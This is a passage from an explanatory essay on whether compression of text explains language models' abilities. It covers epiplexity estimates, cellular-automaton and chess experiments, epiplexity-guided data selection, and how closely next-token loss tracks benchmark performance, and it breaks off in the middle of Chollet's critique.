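Nobody can search all the programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They use prequential coding to count the bits needed to encode the training data and the trained network together, then subtract the bits needed to encode the same data using the finished network. The difference is an estimate of the network's description length. On a graph of loss against the amount of training data, it is the area between the curve and the final loss.

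Suppose a network encodes five items from one dataset at 8, 3, 2, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished network would need 2 bits for each. The total is 17 bits, of which 10 are for the data, so the other 7 are an estimate of what the network learned. On a second dataset, the items take 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits, and the finished network would need 4 bits for each, so the estimate is 30 − 20 = 10 bits. The network learned more from the second dataset, even though its final loss there is higher.

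Epiplexity can be estimated by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. The estimate for each computing budget comes from the combination of network size and amount of data that gives the smallest total description length. The budget covers both training the network and encoding the data with it.

The estimate is not rigorous, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Each of the two totals may exceed the length of the shortest possible code, so their difference can be too high or too low. The subtraction also relies on the chain rule, which fails for programs with a time limit. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly support the estimate in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They prove that, on average, the area is an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters, under the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm produces. Their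 proof covers classifiers that fit their training labels almost perfectly, but language models don't fit text that closely because much of it is unpredictable.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a method that gives a better estimate. A student network generates candidate batches of training data from its own predictions, and a teacher network trained on real data picks one for the student to learn from. The code records only the index of the chosen candidate. Anyone with the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates and repeat the student's training. When the student's predictions already match the teacher's, almost any candidate will do and the choice takes very few bits, so the code contains little of the data's noise. Finzi and colleagues found that the area estimate was usually several times larger than this one, although the two gave mostly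 the same ranking of datasets.

Both estimates still depend on how quickly networks learn. A slow fall in the loss can mean that the data has a lot of structure, or that it has little structure and gradient descent finds it slowly. A network first trained on brackets needed a third fewer tokens to reach the same loss on English, so the area under its loss curve would have been smaller, although the English text was the same. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture and training method among their sources of error, but doubt that these would reverse a large gap between datasets.

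### Three rules that each fit on one line

The length of the program that generates a dataset is a poor guide to what a learner can extract from it, as cellular automata show. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers on three of these rules, using 100 million tokens of data for each. Given a random starting row of 64 cells, the Transformers had to predict the row after 48 steps.

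| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own state, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each step shifts the row by one place and inverts it, so after 48 steps the original pattern has moved 48 places. The networks learned this almost at once. Under rule 30 the loss never improved, although the first row completely determines the final one. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as training continued. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network can learn to recognise these without being able to compute every step.

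In a further experiment with rule 54, enough extra computation led to less structure. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out intermediate rows first. With small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity grew as the budget rose. Above a certain budget, writing out intermediate rows gave the shorter description, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The networks that did this had probably learned the one-line rule and were applying it 48 times.

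This complicates the idea that better compression means richer knowledge, because the best possible compressor of this data needs no concept of a travelling pattern, while a weaker one does. Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in natural data, where the equivalent of the one-line rule would be a simulation of the world from the laws of physics. Within any realistic limit on computation, a network given more of it should find more structure in text.

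### Inferences that the generator never made

In Sutskever's detective story, the author can choose the culprit first, but a reader has to work out who did it. Finzi and colleagues built small tasks with the same asymmetry. A program draws 32 random bits, applies rule 30 four times and prints the result. The network receives the starting bits with the first few missing and must predict the printed row.

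If three bits of the starting row are missing, there are eight possible starting rows. Each bit of the output rules out some of them, and once only one is left, the network can compute the rest. The lowest possible loss for the whole output is therefore about three bits. The networks approached this limit, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing bits, as it would if they were checking every candidate. For small numbers of missing bits, the estimated epiplexity was higher than when the network received the complete starting row, although the program that made the data never had to recover a missing bit.

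An easier task used sequences built from eight symbols. Each symbol had its own list of probabilities for the symbol that follows it, and the networks received only some of these lists. To predict well, they had to use the lists they had and estimate the missing ones from the earlier part of the sequence. Their final loss matched that of a predictor that does both. Epiplexity was higher when the networks received some of the lists than when they received all or none, even though the program that generated the data only looked up probabilities.

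These results support the claim that a predictor can learn more than the generator of its data contained, but they don't show that language models do so when trained on novels. In the artificial tasks, a model can lower its loss only by making the hidden inference, whereas correctly naming the culprit in a novel saves only a few bits over the entire book.

### Chess in two orders

The order of the data can also change how much a network learns. Finzi and colleagues took a large collection of chess games from Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final board. Working out the board from the moves only requires following the rules, while working out the moves from the board requires reconstructing how the game might have reached that position.

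Both versions contain the same information, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on each. The Transformers had a higher loss on the board-first version, and that version's estimated epiplexity was also higher. With small compute budgets the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

The team then fine-tuned both networks on two new tasks. The networks did equally well on puzzles that ask for the best move. The board-first network, despite its higher pretraining loss, was clearly more accurate at judging how far ahead one side is, in hundredths of a pawn.

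Finzi and colleagues attribute the advantage to a richer representation of the board. A simpler explanation for part of it is that both tasks start from a board, and only the board-first network had practised reading one before predicting anything else. But if familiarity with the format explained the whole advantage, we would expect that network to do better on the puzzles too, since choosing a move for a given board is close to what it had practised.

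### What the final loss leaves out

The same division into structure and noise may help explain why training on text has led to broader abilities than training on pictures. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and CIFAR-5M, a large set of small pictures, using networks with up to 160 million parameters. The pictures had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail in individual pixels. Text had the most epiplexity, though this was still a tiny fraction of its total information. Qiu and colleagues also found far more learnable structure in text than in pictures.

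For larger budgets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow. With a trillion tokens and 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about the computation used to train Llama 3 70B, text again had the highest epiplexity. The estimate for pictures rose considerably when each token stood for a patch of the picture instead of a raw value, probably because the network could then attend more to what the picture shows. Epiplexity therefore depends on how data is encoded, so comparisons between text and pictures depend on how each is divided into tokens.

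The comparison fits the history of next-pixel prediction, which largely fell out of use while next-token prediction spread. It can't establish why this happened, because web text, unlike pictures, also includes examples of many of the tasks that people later give models.

In this framework, the final loss is the time-bounded entropy per token. It measures what the network still can't predict, not how much it learned. Comparing the losses on two datasets therefore doesn't show which one the network learned more from. Comparing losses is more meaningful for models trained on the same text, where a lower loss usually means that the model has found more of the structure. Even then, networks with the same loss can have descriptions of different lengths. Qiu and colleagues found that at equal loss, larger networks compress to much shorter codes than smaller ones, despite having more parameters.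 This supports Sutskever's view that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor, since they predict equally well with a simpler program.

Finzi and colleagues stress that more structure is not necessarily more useful. A corpus written in an invented language with thousands of arbitrary grammatical rules would have high epiplexity, but learning it might help with nothing else. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) prove a similar point about a formula other researchers use to approximate epiplexity during training. Two representations can get the same score even though a linear classifier is always right with one and no better than chance with the other.

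### Choosing and generating training data

If epiplexity predicts how well learning carries over to new tasks, developers could use it to choose their training data. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested this in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). They first trained a separate model with 124 million parameters on each of five kinds of text, including scientific papers, program code and Wikipedia. The estimated epiplexity of the text correlated at 0.88 with the model's average score on seven tasks it had not trained for. With only five data points, the correlation is suggestive at best (p = 0.05).

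Their selection method, EpiSelect, fits a curve to the loss on each source of text during training. It uses the curves to predict where more tokens would add the most epiplexity, then draws more often from those sources. On a collection with 30 sources, Su and colleagues compared it with sampling each source in proportion to its size and with ADO, an earlier method that favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest. At 124 million parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 38.7 per cent with proportional sampling, 39.4 with ADO and 39.5 with EpiSelect. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 42.2, 42.8 and 43.3. The gain over ADO at the larger size is bigger than the variation between training runs, but it is only half a percentage point.

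They also found that an older collection, the Pile, is a poor test of selection methods. A model trained only on its largest source, general web text, did better than one trained on ADO's selection from the whole collection. This result favours relevance as an explanation, since general web text probably resembles the test tasks more closely than scientific papers or code do.

For their second method, EpiGen, Su and colleagues had one copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, write training text for another. They rewarded the writer whenever its latest text lowered the learner's loss on everything the writer had written so far. For comparison, they tried a writer that received no training, one rewarded for writing predictable text, and one rewarded only for the learner's improvement on the latest batch. The table shows each learner's loss on real web text and its average score on seven language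 tasks after fine-tuning. The losses are converted from the published perplexities, which express the same quantity on a different scale.

| Learner's extra training text | Loss on real text (bits per token) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 | 73.9 |
| From an untrained writer | 4.73 | 76.0 |
| From EpiGen | 4.78 | 76.7 |
| From a writer rewarded for predictable text | 5.04 | 75.9 |
| From a writer rewarded on the latest batch only | 4.86 | 76.3 |

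The other rewards failed as the theory would predict. Rewarding predictability produced endless repetition, and rewarding progress on the latest batch pushed the text towards noise. EpiGen's text stayed closer to ordinary English.

The task scores are weaker evidence for epiplexity. Every learner improved, and text from the untrained writer accounts for 2.1 points of EpiGen's 2.8-point gain. The score without extra text varied by about 1.6 points between runs, more than the differences between the writers. When the writer and learner started from random weights, the method did not improve scores, so the useful structure seems to have come from GPT-2's original training. Su and colleagues also note that their models were small and that both methods maximise a proxy for epiplexity.

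### Passing every test of a given size

Epiplexity measures how much a limited learner extracts from data, but it does not guarantee that the learner's output will be good. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove such a guarantee in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They consider tests that take the beginning of a real document and the k tokens that follow, and classify those tokens as written by a person or by the model. A test might check whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a calculation is correct. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones.

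A general inequality limits this advantage when a model is nearly perfect. If the model's loss per token, measured in natural logarithms, exceeds the lowest possible value by δ, no test of k tokens can have an advantage above √(kδ/2). With an excess of 0.01, the limit is 22 percentage points for tests of ten tokens. For tests of 200 tokens it is 100 points, so the inequality no longer constrains the advantage.

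Cao and Vempala's theorem applies to recurrent networks and requires only that a slightly larger network could not predict much better. The loss need not be close to the lowest possible value. If a test has an advantage of α, one can build an improved model by multiplying the probability of every continuation the test flags by e<sup>−α</sup> and then rescaling. This lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token and makes the network only a little larger. If the best network of the larger size doesn't achieve such a reduction, no such test exists. Developers never need to find the test, because minimising the loss takes it into account.

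For tests of ten tokens with an advantage of 10 percentage points, the guaranteed reduction in loss is 0.00025 nats per token, or about 0.0004 bits. This is a precise counterpart to Gwern's argument that tiny differences in loss can reflect serious errors. The theorem also explains how training a network to predict single tokens can produce coherent passages. The network size required grows only polynomially with the length of the passage and the size of the tests, and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

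The theorem limits the network's size but not its running time, which can grow exponentially with k. The improved model has to consider every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>47</sup> continuations of ten tokens. Yudkowsky's example of products followed by their prime factors shows why a long running time can't always be avoided. A small test can check the factors, so a model that passes it has to find them. The theorem allows enough time to do so, which real language models don't have.

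The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best network of its size, which gradient descent often fails to do. It applies only to documents like those in the training data, so a model could pass every test on them and still fail at a new kind of task.

### Sutskever's guarantee under a time limit

These results repair the compression argument more than they replace it. Epiplexity is itself part of a description length, and a network still acquires structure by learning to encode data briefly. But the network is now judged against the best program that fits its computational budget, rather than an ideal compressor that no computer can run, so being unable to predict pseudorandom bits no longer counts as a failure.

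However, the repair weakens Sutskever's guarantee, because his step from conditional to joint compression relied on the chain rule, which no longer holds with a time limit. The chess experiment shows that the order of the data can affect what a network learns, so a guarantee for real networks would have to account for order. Neither Finzi and colleagues nor Cao and Vempala prove that a network trained on X will have low regret on a different task Y.

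Epiplexity also does not measure the quantity the argument depends on most, which is how much shorter the description of a new task becomes for a model that has already learned from the pretraining text. The two corpora in the example would still have an epiplexity of 5 megabits each if they shared no rules, but learning one would then not help with the other. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional form of epiplexity and suggest using it to find which additional data would most help a particular pretrained model, but they do not pursue this.

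## How closely compression tracks performance on tasks

Developers often choose between models by next-token loss because they expect a model with lower loss to produce better translations, programs and answers. The theory of limited learners doesn't guarantee this for a new task, but two other arguments connect loss to particular tasks. Several groups have also measured how closely task scores track loss in real models.

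### Tasks written as text

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, argued that next-token prediction already includes tasks such as translation. A document can contain an instruction to translate, then an English sentence, then its French version. Supervised training counts the loss only on the French tokens, while next-token training counts the same loss on every token. A model with the lowest possible loss on the whole document therefore also has the lowest possible loss on the translation.

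Web pages rarely set out a task neatly, but they often contain examples of one. For translation, one page in GPT-2's training text quotes someone who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". Radford and colleagues guessed that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks in order to predict the text. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems on a reading test without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

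The argument covers only the lowest possible loss. Two imperfect models can have the same loss on the document even if one is better at predicting the English and the other is better at predicting the French. In preliminary experiments with neatly written tasks, large models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

Predicting text well also isn't quite the same as doing the task. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 got 52.66 per cent right. Most of its wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words, which seldom end a sentence, and accuracy rose to 63.24 per cent with no further training. The gain came from fitting the answers to the task rather than from better text prediction.

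### A guarantee for sorting text

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a result for models whose loss is merely close to the minimum. It applies to classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Add the words "This movie is" to the review and look at the model's probabilities for the next word. If "good" is more likely than "boring", the review is probably favourable. More generally, one can give each word in the vocabulary a positive or negative weight, multiply it by the word's probability and add up the results. The sign of the total gives the answer. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if this method works well with the true probabilities. They proved that for such a task

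classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

where τ is the loss that remains even with the true probabilities, B is the largest weight, and ε is how far the model's next-token loss exceeds the lowest possible, in natural logarithms. The last quantity, γ, measures how well the training text covers the task. Each of the task's inputs must be at least γ times as common in the training text as in the task.

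The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. If the loss in some context is ε above the minimum, the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most √(2ε) in total. No weight is larger than B, so the weighted sum is off by at most B√(2ε).

Suppose ε is 0.01 and B is 1. This value of B is about the best case, because it requires nearly all the probability to fall on words that indicate sentiment, such as "good" and "boring". If the training text consists entirely of film reviews, γ is 1 and the second term is 0.14. If reviews make up a thousandth of the text, the term is about 4.5. The guarantee is then useless, because a classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of only 1 on the usual scale. To bring the term back to 0.14, ε would have to be 0.00001.

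The bound is so weak because it allows for the worst case, in which all of the model's excess loss falls on the reviews. Saunshi and colleagues point out that the excess loss on reviews could be a thousand times the average while the model is perfect on everything else. If errors are spread evenly, a refined version of the theorem gives a bound almost as strong as if the training text were all reviews. The theorem does not cover tasks with inputs that could never occur in the training text.

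A classifier using only a small GPT-2 model's probabilities for at most 30 chosen words labelled 82.6 per cent of film-review sentences correctly. A linear classifier using the model's internal features reached 87.5 per cent. Sentence completion thus accounts for much of the model's success at this task, but the internal features contain further information that helps with classification.

### A millionth of a bit

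Most tasks make up far less than a thousandth of web text, so a model can improve greatly at one while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a four-choice exam question. Going from guessing to certainty about the right answer saves two bits per question, so a model could go from 25 per cent to 100 per cent on the exam while its average loss fell by two millionths of a bit, far too little to see on a loss curve.

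Learning a rare skill can substantially reduce the total code length even if it barely changes the average loss. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, a skill that saves one bit on one in every million tokens saves 15 megabits in total. An ideal compressor would learn that skill if it took fewer than 15 megabits to describe.

Average loss can therefore predict a score on a task only if models that improve on ordinary text also tend to improve on the task's few tokens, which a lower average does not guarantee.

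### Thirty-one models on a line

Huang and colleagues found that compression and task performance tend to improve together. They tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. To measure compression, they collected about 100 million characters of related text for each area, from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers respectively. All of it dated from the second half of 2023 or shortly before, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context because a longer window would have improved compression without helping on the short benchmark questions.

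The correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95 in each area and −0.93 overall. A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a straight line, with higher scores for fewer bits per character. Scores typically missed the overall line by about 3 percentage points, not much more than rewording the prompts can shift them. Models with unusual architectures fell on the same line as ordinary Transformers.

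Several choices helped make the line so straight. Huang and colleagues used only base models and left out poorly trained ones, whose scores are mostly noise. They also excluded Alibaba's three Qwen models from the mathematics fit because a statistical test suggested that these had been trained on benchmark questions. This exclusion was reasonable, but it shows that a developer can raise a score without improving compression to match. Only 19 of the models were general-purpose, and they came from nine series. Models in one series usually share much of their design and data, so they are not fully independent data points.

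The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, for example when the team compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. Even a modest mismatch weakened it, from −0.93 with textbooks to −0.89 with web pages on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. On a test that asks models to solve mathematics problems by writing programs, scores tracked compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers more closely than compression of either alone. This fits Sutskever's argument, since X should help with Y only to the extent that they share structure. But it counts against treating compression of any large text as a measure of general intelligence, an idea the paper's title, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, might suggest.

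### Newer code models

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), Xuyang, Luo and colleagues plotted newer code models in the same way and found no clear line. They suspected that the scores might not reflect the models' abilities. Some base models had probably seen instructions and answers during pretraining, which raised their scores, while others wrote correct code in a form that the grading software could not extract.

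Their remedy, Format Annealing, is a short round of extra training on 4,995 examples formatted like the benchmark questions. The examples came from public code the models had probably already seen, so the training should teach the format without teaching much programming. Training stops once no more than 1 per cent of a model's answers are empty. On one Python benchmark, StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1. Xuyang and colleagues then tested the models on nine benchmarks, including some for repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. They measured compression on 17 million characters from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

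The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, rather than adding the same number of points. If each saving of 0.1 bits per character multiplies the score by 1.5, a model at 16 per cent rises to 24, then 36, then 54. Any short stretch of such a curve looks nearly straight, which may be why Huang and colleagues saw a straight line.

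Success rates on programming problems can rise faster as a model saves more bits because a program usually passes its tests only if all of it is right. Each bit saved on a particular answer doubles the probability that the model writes it, which is a small gain from 1/64 to 1/32 and a large one from 1/4 to 1/2. If that were the only correct answer, the logarithm of the success rate would be a straight line in bits by definition. Most problems have many correct programs, so this is only approximate, but it produces the same kind of curve. It is a simpler explanation than Gwern's argument that the last bits a model saves are the most valuable, because it doesn't assume that later bits reflect deeper understanding.

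The case for the logarithm is also weaker than the correlation suggests. Xuyang and colleagues chose it after finding a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one. But these figures can't be compared if the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second is an error in the score itself. Cleaning up the scores may have helped restore the relationship more than changing the curve did.

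The fit was worse for single tasks than for the average, and it was poor for the database language SQL. On McEval, a test covering many programming languages, a model with 1.5 billion parameters clearly beat the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family because of its results in C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that bits per character can't yet replace benchmarks.

Neither shape can hold over the whole range, because no score can exceed 100 per cent and guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. The full curve is probably closer to an S-shape. Huang and colleagues left out the weak models at the bottom. They saw signs of flattening at the top on HellaSwag, a common-sense test where the average score was above 80 per cent.

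### Equal loss, unequal transfer

A correlation across many models does not show whether two models with the same loss are equally useful. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in hidden tokens, as BERT does. In one experiment, a randomly generated grammar produced the sentences, and the models' new tasks were to identify the grammatical categories at particular places in a sentence's structure.

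| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A (%) | Accuracy on task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The first two rows show networks of the same design with 235 million parameters. The second was trained with an extra objective that made it worse at later tasks but barely changed its loss. The lookup table, which represents each sentence only by the true probabilities of its hidden tokens, has the lowest possible loss but the worst results on later tasks.

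The table shows that Saunshi and colleagues' theorem explains only part of what networks can do. The theorem assumes that a classifier works from the predicted probabilities, but in these results a classifier did far better with an ordinary network's internal features than with the true probabilities. The network must therefore represent the grammar in a more usable form than its predictions do.

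Larger models also outperformed smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the dataset. Some models kept improving on the new tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues trace these differences to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. On a third task, the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the network trained to transfer badly as around the ordinary one. Text is always partly unpredictable, so the updates in gradient descent stay noisy even at the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues proved that this noise gradually moves the network towards flatter solutions.

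They also worked out a small case exactly, using strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and one bracket hidden. A network can identify the hidden bracket with two neurons that count the difference between opening and closing brackets, or with many random features that in effect memorise the answers. Both solutions have zero loss. The new task is to count the difference in any string, balanced or not. The flattest solution uses counting, and after n examples it solves the new task perfectly with a probability of at least 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>, or about 99.9 per cent for ten examples.

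These results undermine the loss as a measure of what a model has learned, but not necessarily the compression argument. A flat solution should take fewer bits to describe, because its weights can change slightly without raising the loss and so don't need to be stated precisely. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks have shorter descriptions than smaller ones at equal loss, and Liu and colleagues' larger networks transferred better. Description length and epiplexity may therefore distinguish models with the same loss. No one has shown this for the experiments in the table, which used simplified text. Real language models are still well above the lowest possible loss.

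### People are worse at predicting text

Low loss on text isn't necessary for ability, since people are capable at many tasks but poor at predicting tokens. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess web text one token at a time. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, a 125-million-parameter model that can barely write a coherent page. Seven people who made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, did no better than the rest.

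Part of the gap arose because people aren't used to reading text split into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words.

Top-choice accuracy doesn't measure how confident a predictor is, so a second experiment estimated people's loss. People can't state 50,000 probabilities for every token, so 54 players instead saw a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one from a small GPT-2 model, and chose one of 11 levels of confidence about which was real. From many of these comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated how much probability people gave to the real token. People again did worse than the small GPT-2. The estimate is rough because it penalises overconfidence heavily and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

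Predicting a text can be harder than writing one, partly because it requires knowing names and facts that few people know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), a critique, notes that models may have beaten people at predicting text because the models store more general knowledge, and that this result doesn't show that they can plan.

The result counts against Gwern's claim that a model which predicts text as well as people do can improve further only through reasoning and common sense. Small models predicted web text better than people long before they could reason like them, apparently because they had learned more about what people tend to write. The result also means that the line through Huang and colleagues' models can't be extended to people, because a person's bits per character would make them appear less able than GPT-2. The relationship holds among systems with similar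 designs that learn from similar text.

### Models that get worse after fine-tuning

Most people use models that developers have trained further on instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a better base model can end up worse than a weaker one after this training. They compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction training, however, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about as well as one from 1.5 trillion.

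To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and fine-tuning with fixed settings affected them similarly. Longer-trained models start from a lower loss, but their loss rises more when their weights change. At some point, the larger rise outweighs the lower starting loss. Gentler fine-tuning delays that point, but the model learns less of the new task.

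This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that longer training made models flatter. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues' models had already reached the lowest possible loss, while Springer and colleagues' models were still improving. Both teams found that models more sensitive to changes in their weights did worse on later tasks.

It is unclear how far the problem extends. Springer and colleagues did not see it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may only appear when a small model trains on far more text than its size warrants. It still directly contradicts the idea that a lower pretraining loss always gives a better final model.

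*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) studied models of about half a billion to a billion parameters. The amount of weight decay (the pull of a model's weights towards zero) that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Models with lower loss usually did better on these tasks, but some did worse than models with higher loss.

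### What a model's representations keep

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compared models' task scores with lossy compression inside the network. They estimated how much information a model's activations contain about the token it has just read and how much they contain about the tokens that follow. They then divided the second amount by the first, because an efficient representation keeps only what helps with prediction. All the estimates came from 10,000 samples of general web text, not from the benchmarks.

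Across 47 open-weight models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. The amount of information about the following tokens was, on its own, almost uncorrelated with the score (0.08). Better models mainly kept less information about individual tokens and more about short sequences of them. The relationship held for mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not for following instructions.

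A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. It is far weaker than the one Huang and colleagues found, but the two correlations use different measures of compression. Code length depends on a model's predictions, while this ratio depends on its internal activations. Shani and colleagues had found no link between MMLU scores and how compactly models cluster words, so how closely compression tracks performance depends heavily on how compression is defined.

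Conklin and colleagues found that another quantity predicted performance better. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters had preferred, and measured how well a model's activations distinguished the preferred answers from the others. This measure had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark scores. Training after pretraining can increase the information about preferences in a model's activations while hardly changing how much the model compresses its input. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how thoroughly developers had trained each model to answer questions, which also affects its benchmark scores. Even so, two equally compact representations can keep different information, some of it more useful than the rest.

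### Scale, data and cause

Loss and task scores could be correlated without either affecting the other, because training a bigger model on more text both lowers its loss and raises its scores. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) suggests that this joint effect of scale is one reason researchers came to rely on loss as a stand-in for performance. The choice of training data can have a similar effect. For example, adding more mathematics will improve both a model's compression of mathematics papers and its mathematics scores.

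A common cause is partly compatible with Sutskever's account, in which learning shared structure also both lowers the loss and improves performance. The two explanations make different predictions when researchers lower the loss without adding parameters or text. If only scale matters, scores should stay the same.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests seven ways of varying a limited amount of text during training, using models of 150 million parameters. All seven models had higher average accuracy than the model trained on unvaried text, which scored 41.0 per cent, and loss also improved overall. But the model with the lowest loss ranked second in accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy, about as much as scores vary by chance for models of this size.

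*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two training methods on a model of 130 million parameters and found that a gap of 0.017 in loss brought no advantage on seven tasks. At the rate just given, such a gap would make a difference of between 0.3 and 0.7 points, which is too small for tests on models of this size to detect. The result is therefore little evidence either way on whether compression tracks performance.

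*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides broader evidence. It varied both model size and the way a limited supply of text was stretched. Average accuracy on five language tasks lay on a single curve when plotted against bits per byte on held-out text, so size and data strategy made no visible difference beyond their effect on compression. This is expected if whatever lowers the loss also produces the ability, and hard to explain if scale improves ability in some separate way. On harder tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, the study measured how many bits the models needed to encode the correct answers, because models this small rarely got the answers right. A link between compression and this measure is less surprising than a link between compression and accuracy, since both quantities are code lengths.

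In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, measuring bits on the answers gave much smoother trends than measuring accuracy. This measure also counts only the tokens that belong to the task, so changes in performance on the task aren't hidden in an average over other text.

Changes to a model's architecture are more likely to weaken the relationship between loss and task performance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a very deep design that did better on tasks than a standard one despite a slightly higher training loss. Other designs lower the loss without improving reasoning. Loss seems to predict performance well among similar models with a wide range of losses, but poorly among models with different designs or training methods and nearly the same loss. This is roughly what one would expect if low loss results from the structure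 a model has learned and does not itself cause the model's abilities.

Recent work still relies on Huang and colleagues' result. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates popular open models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use, and finds that models of different sizes within a series get similar ratings. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites the near-linear correlation as its starting point and extends the use of code length to whole systems of models, tools and search. Nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison on the leading models of 2026. This would be difficult because the comparison needs base models, and developers have trained the leading models further on instructions and rewards.

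## Reasoning and new problems

Among similar models, a lower loss usually goes with higher test scores. Some critics accept this but deny that compression is enough for general ability. They argue that a model that compresses past text well has learned what it needed to compress that text, and that a new kind of problem may require something else. Even Rae expected some limitations to persist.

### The shortest program for the past

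François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, gave an unusually exact version of this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet distinguishes a skill from the process that produces it. A finished chess program may be very skilled, but it is only the output of that process. Intelligence, on this definition, is the efficiency with which a learner turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. The case against compression then has four steps:

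1. Many different programs would have given the right response to every situation in training.
2. The shortest of them leaves out everything those responses did not require.
3. Later situations may differ from the earlier ones, and the right responses to them may depend on something the shortest program left out.
4. A learner that keeps only the shortest program will then fail.

Chollet illustrates this with two labelled points on a line, one at −0.75 that is false and one at 0.15 that is true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but this rule mislabels a new point at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Similarly, a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get sweets would be badly prepared for later life.

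The paper also defines a measure of how far the past falls short. Let P be the shortest program that is perfect in training, and S the shortest program that does well enough afterwards. The generalization difficulty of the task is

K(S|P) / K(S)

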